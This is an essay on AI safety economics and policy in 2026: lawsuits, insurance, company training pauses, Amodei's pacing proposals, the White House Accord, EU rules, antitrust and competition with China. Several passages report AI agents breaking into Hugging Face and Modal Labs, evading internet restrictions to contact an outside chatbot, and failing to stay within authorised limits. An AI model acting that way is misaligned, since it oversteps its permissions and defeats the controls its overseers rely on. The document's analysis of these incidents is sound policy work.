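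Even a user who is harmed may not realise it. Anthropic's prospectus says that AI's effects on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Buyers can't choose the safer product if the developers don't yet know which one is safer. For now, safety seems to attract buyers mainly when it means reliability, data protection and control over what an agent does.

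### Harm to outsiders, lawsuits and insurance

A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought the model used in the attack, in which case it can't punish the developer by switching to a safer model.

Developers share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives each company a good reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself. If an accident cost the industry $100 billion in sales, a company with 30% of the market might lose $30 billion, while its competitors lost the rest.

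Lawsuits can make a company pay people who were never its customers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. The law allowed large fixed damages, and the lawyers could list the books. A hospital would find it much harder to prove that an attacker succeeded because of a particular chatbot. Lawsuits may also change products before a court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.

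The threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer would be bankrupt after losing $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only 1% of that, or $10 billion. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation, and says that following the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

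Insurance could give companies an earlier financial reason to be careful, because an insurer can inspect a company and charge a careless one more. The American nuclear industry does something like this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their shared insurer uses the institute's ratings to set premiums.

AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have few past claims to use in setting prices, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that refuses to cover AI leaves the developer with more of the risk, but also loses the chance to require better precautions.

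### What restraint cost in 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026, sometimes delaying their own work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For two weeks in August, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

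OpenAI gave up research time on its best models. Its rivals made no obvious gain, because OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model impressed some of Anthropic's customers. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it also stopped evaluations and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, accepting a delay of unknown length.

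OpenAI also limited what customers could do with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under the Preparedness Framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI gave up sales to security teams with legitimate uses for those abilities, mainly to protect people other than its customers, which a market would not be expected to reward. No public figures show whether those teams moved to a rival. One rival, Anthropic, had also held back its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos.

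OpenAI did not go ahead with the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released two new Claude models on 9 November. These rivals faced less competition for a few weeks, until OpenAI released another flagship that month, but they would probably have released their models anyway. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage the business that bought it, so in this case OpenAI's commercial interest largely matched the public's interest in safety.

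Anthropic may have given up more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

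Anthropic used the time to improve security and work on making its models follow human intentions. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

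Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the delay is probably real, even if outsiders can't check its length. It is too early to say whether rivals will benefit, since a model that starts training in January will not reach customers for some time. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day, but investors clearly did not panic.

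### Attempts to bind every company

In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a rule that applies to every company. The people who build these models have begun to ask for such a rule.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories called for an international effort and were particularly concerned about AI that automates its own development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The statement does not by itself make any company slow down. OpenAI supported it as a company and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future"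 (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators check safety, and companies would also need them to verify that rivals were keeping to any limit on progress. According to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

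In the November essay, Amodei asks Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Researchers could study the new model during the wait, and a government agency could extend it. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators, and powers for the authorities to stop a company from training or releasing a model that fails safety standards. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

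An invented example shows why the length matters. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 30% faster than the model before it. If researchers must wait w days before using it, their average speed, compared with using only the old model, is:

speed = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − w ÷ 120)

| Wait | Average speed | Slowdown caused by the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.30 | 0% |
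| 14 days | 1.265 | About 3% |
| 60 days | 1.15 | About 12% |
| 90 days | 1.075 | About 17% |

A 14-day wait would hardly slow this company. It would have more effect if new models arrived faster, which is the situation Amodei fears most. If a company finished a model every 30 days, a 90-day wait would keep its three newest models out of capability research at any time. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own rule and decides which projects qualify, so an outside evaluator would need to check those decisions.

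President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor.

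Illinois has passed a law that requires outside safety audits of large AI developers. The value of such audits depends on the standard the auditor uses and on who pays. If auditors only confirm that a company followed its own plan, the company can pass with a weak plan.

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could delay a dangerous product in Europe, but they do not limit the pace of research.

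| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Appeal to government | Asks for tools that could limit speed |
| Amodei's September essay | Two companies promised evaluators | Checks safety; coordinated limits remain a proposal |
| Amodei's November essay | Proposal to Congress | Would limit speed, check safety and require disclosure |
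| White House Accord | Voluntary | Checks safety |
| California's reporting law | In force | Requires disclosure |
| Illinois audit law | Passed | Checks safety |
| EU rules | In force | Require disclosure and check safety |

None of the laws in the table limits how fast a company may improve its models. Congress could change this after Democrats take control in January, but Amodei's essay only outlines a bill. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

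### Would rules protect the companies that already lead?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large developers would welcome rules that only they can afford to follow, and could use them to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports.

Amodei answers the first complaint by proposing to regulate only companies at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly calls for fewer hurdles for smaller developers. A company that can pay billions of dollars for chips can probably pay for an audit too. A waiting period might even help challengers, because the companies whose new models speed up research the most would lose the most by waiting.

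But exempting every newcomer would be risky. In New York, new garages facing competition were more inclined to be lenient than established ones. A limit based on what a model can do would be safer than one based on the company's age or size. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei proposes clear procedures for any order to stop a model, and companies could presumably challenge such an order in court.

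### Could a joint slowdown break competition law?

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

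*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies already fear attracting regulators' attention if they work together on safety, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what they would permit. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building general AI first.

Much depends on how companies slow down. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous abilities:

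- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together.
- They all use one auditor, and all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

A company that acts alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement with a rival, but it also puts little pressure on other companies. A pact between companies carries more legal risk. Legislation avoids most of that risk, because companies that obey a law have not conspired to restrict their output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

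### What about companies in other countries?

The political objection is that American rules would leave Chinese developers, who are only months behind, free to catch up. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese critics called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold their country back (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

A lead gives American companies some time for safety work, but they can use it only once. In the example above, a 90-day wait made research about 17% slower. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, that slowdown would shorten the American lead by about two months each year. A seven-month lead would last about three and a half years, and a four-month lead about two.

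Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and making it harder to steal or copy American models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). These measures might work, but they make it harder to persuade China to join the global agreement he wants. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could warn each side of an accident but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

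Governments can apply safety checks to foreign companies more easily than they can limit those companies' research. The EU's rules cover any developer that sells in Europe, just as its safety standards cover any foreign airline that lands at its airports. A Chinese company that wants European customers has to accept the same tests as an American one, although the EU can't control what either company does with a model it doesn't offer in Europe.
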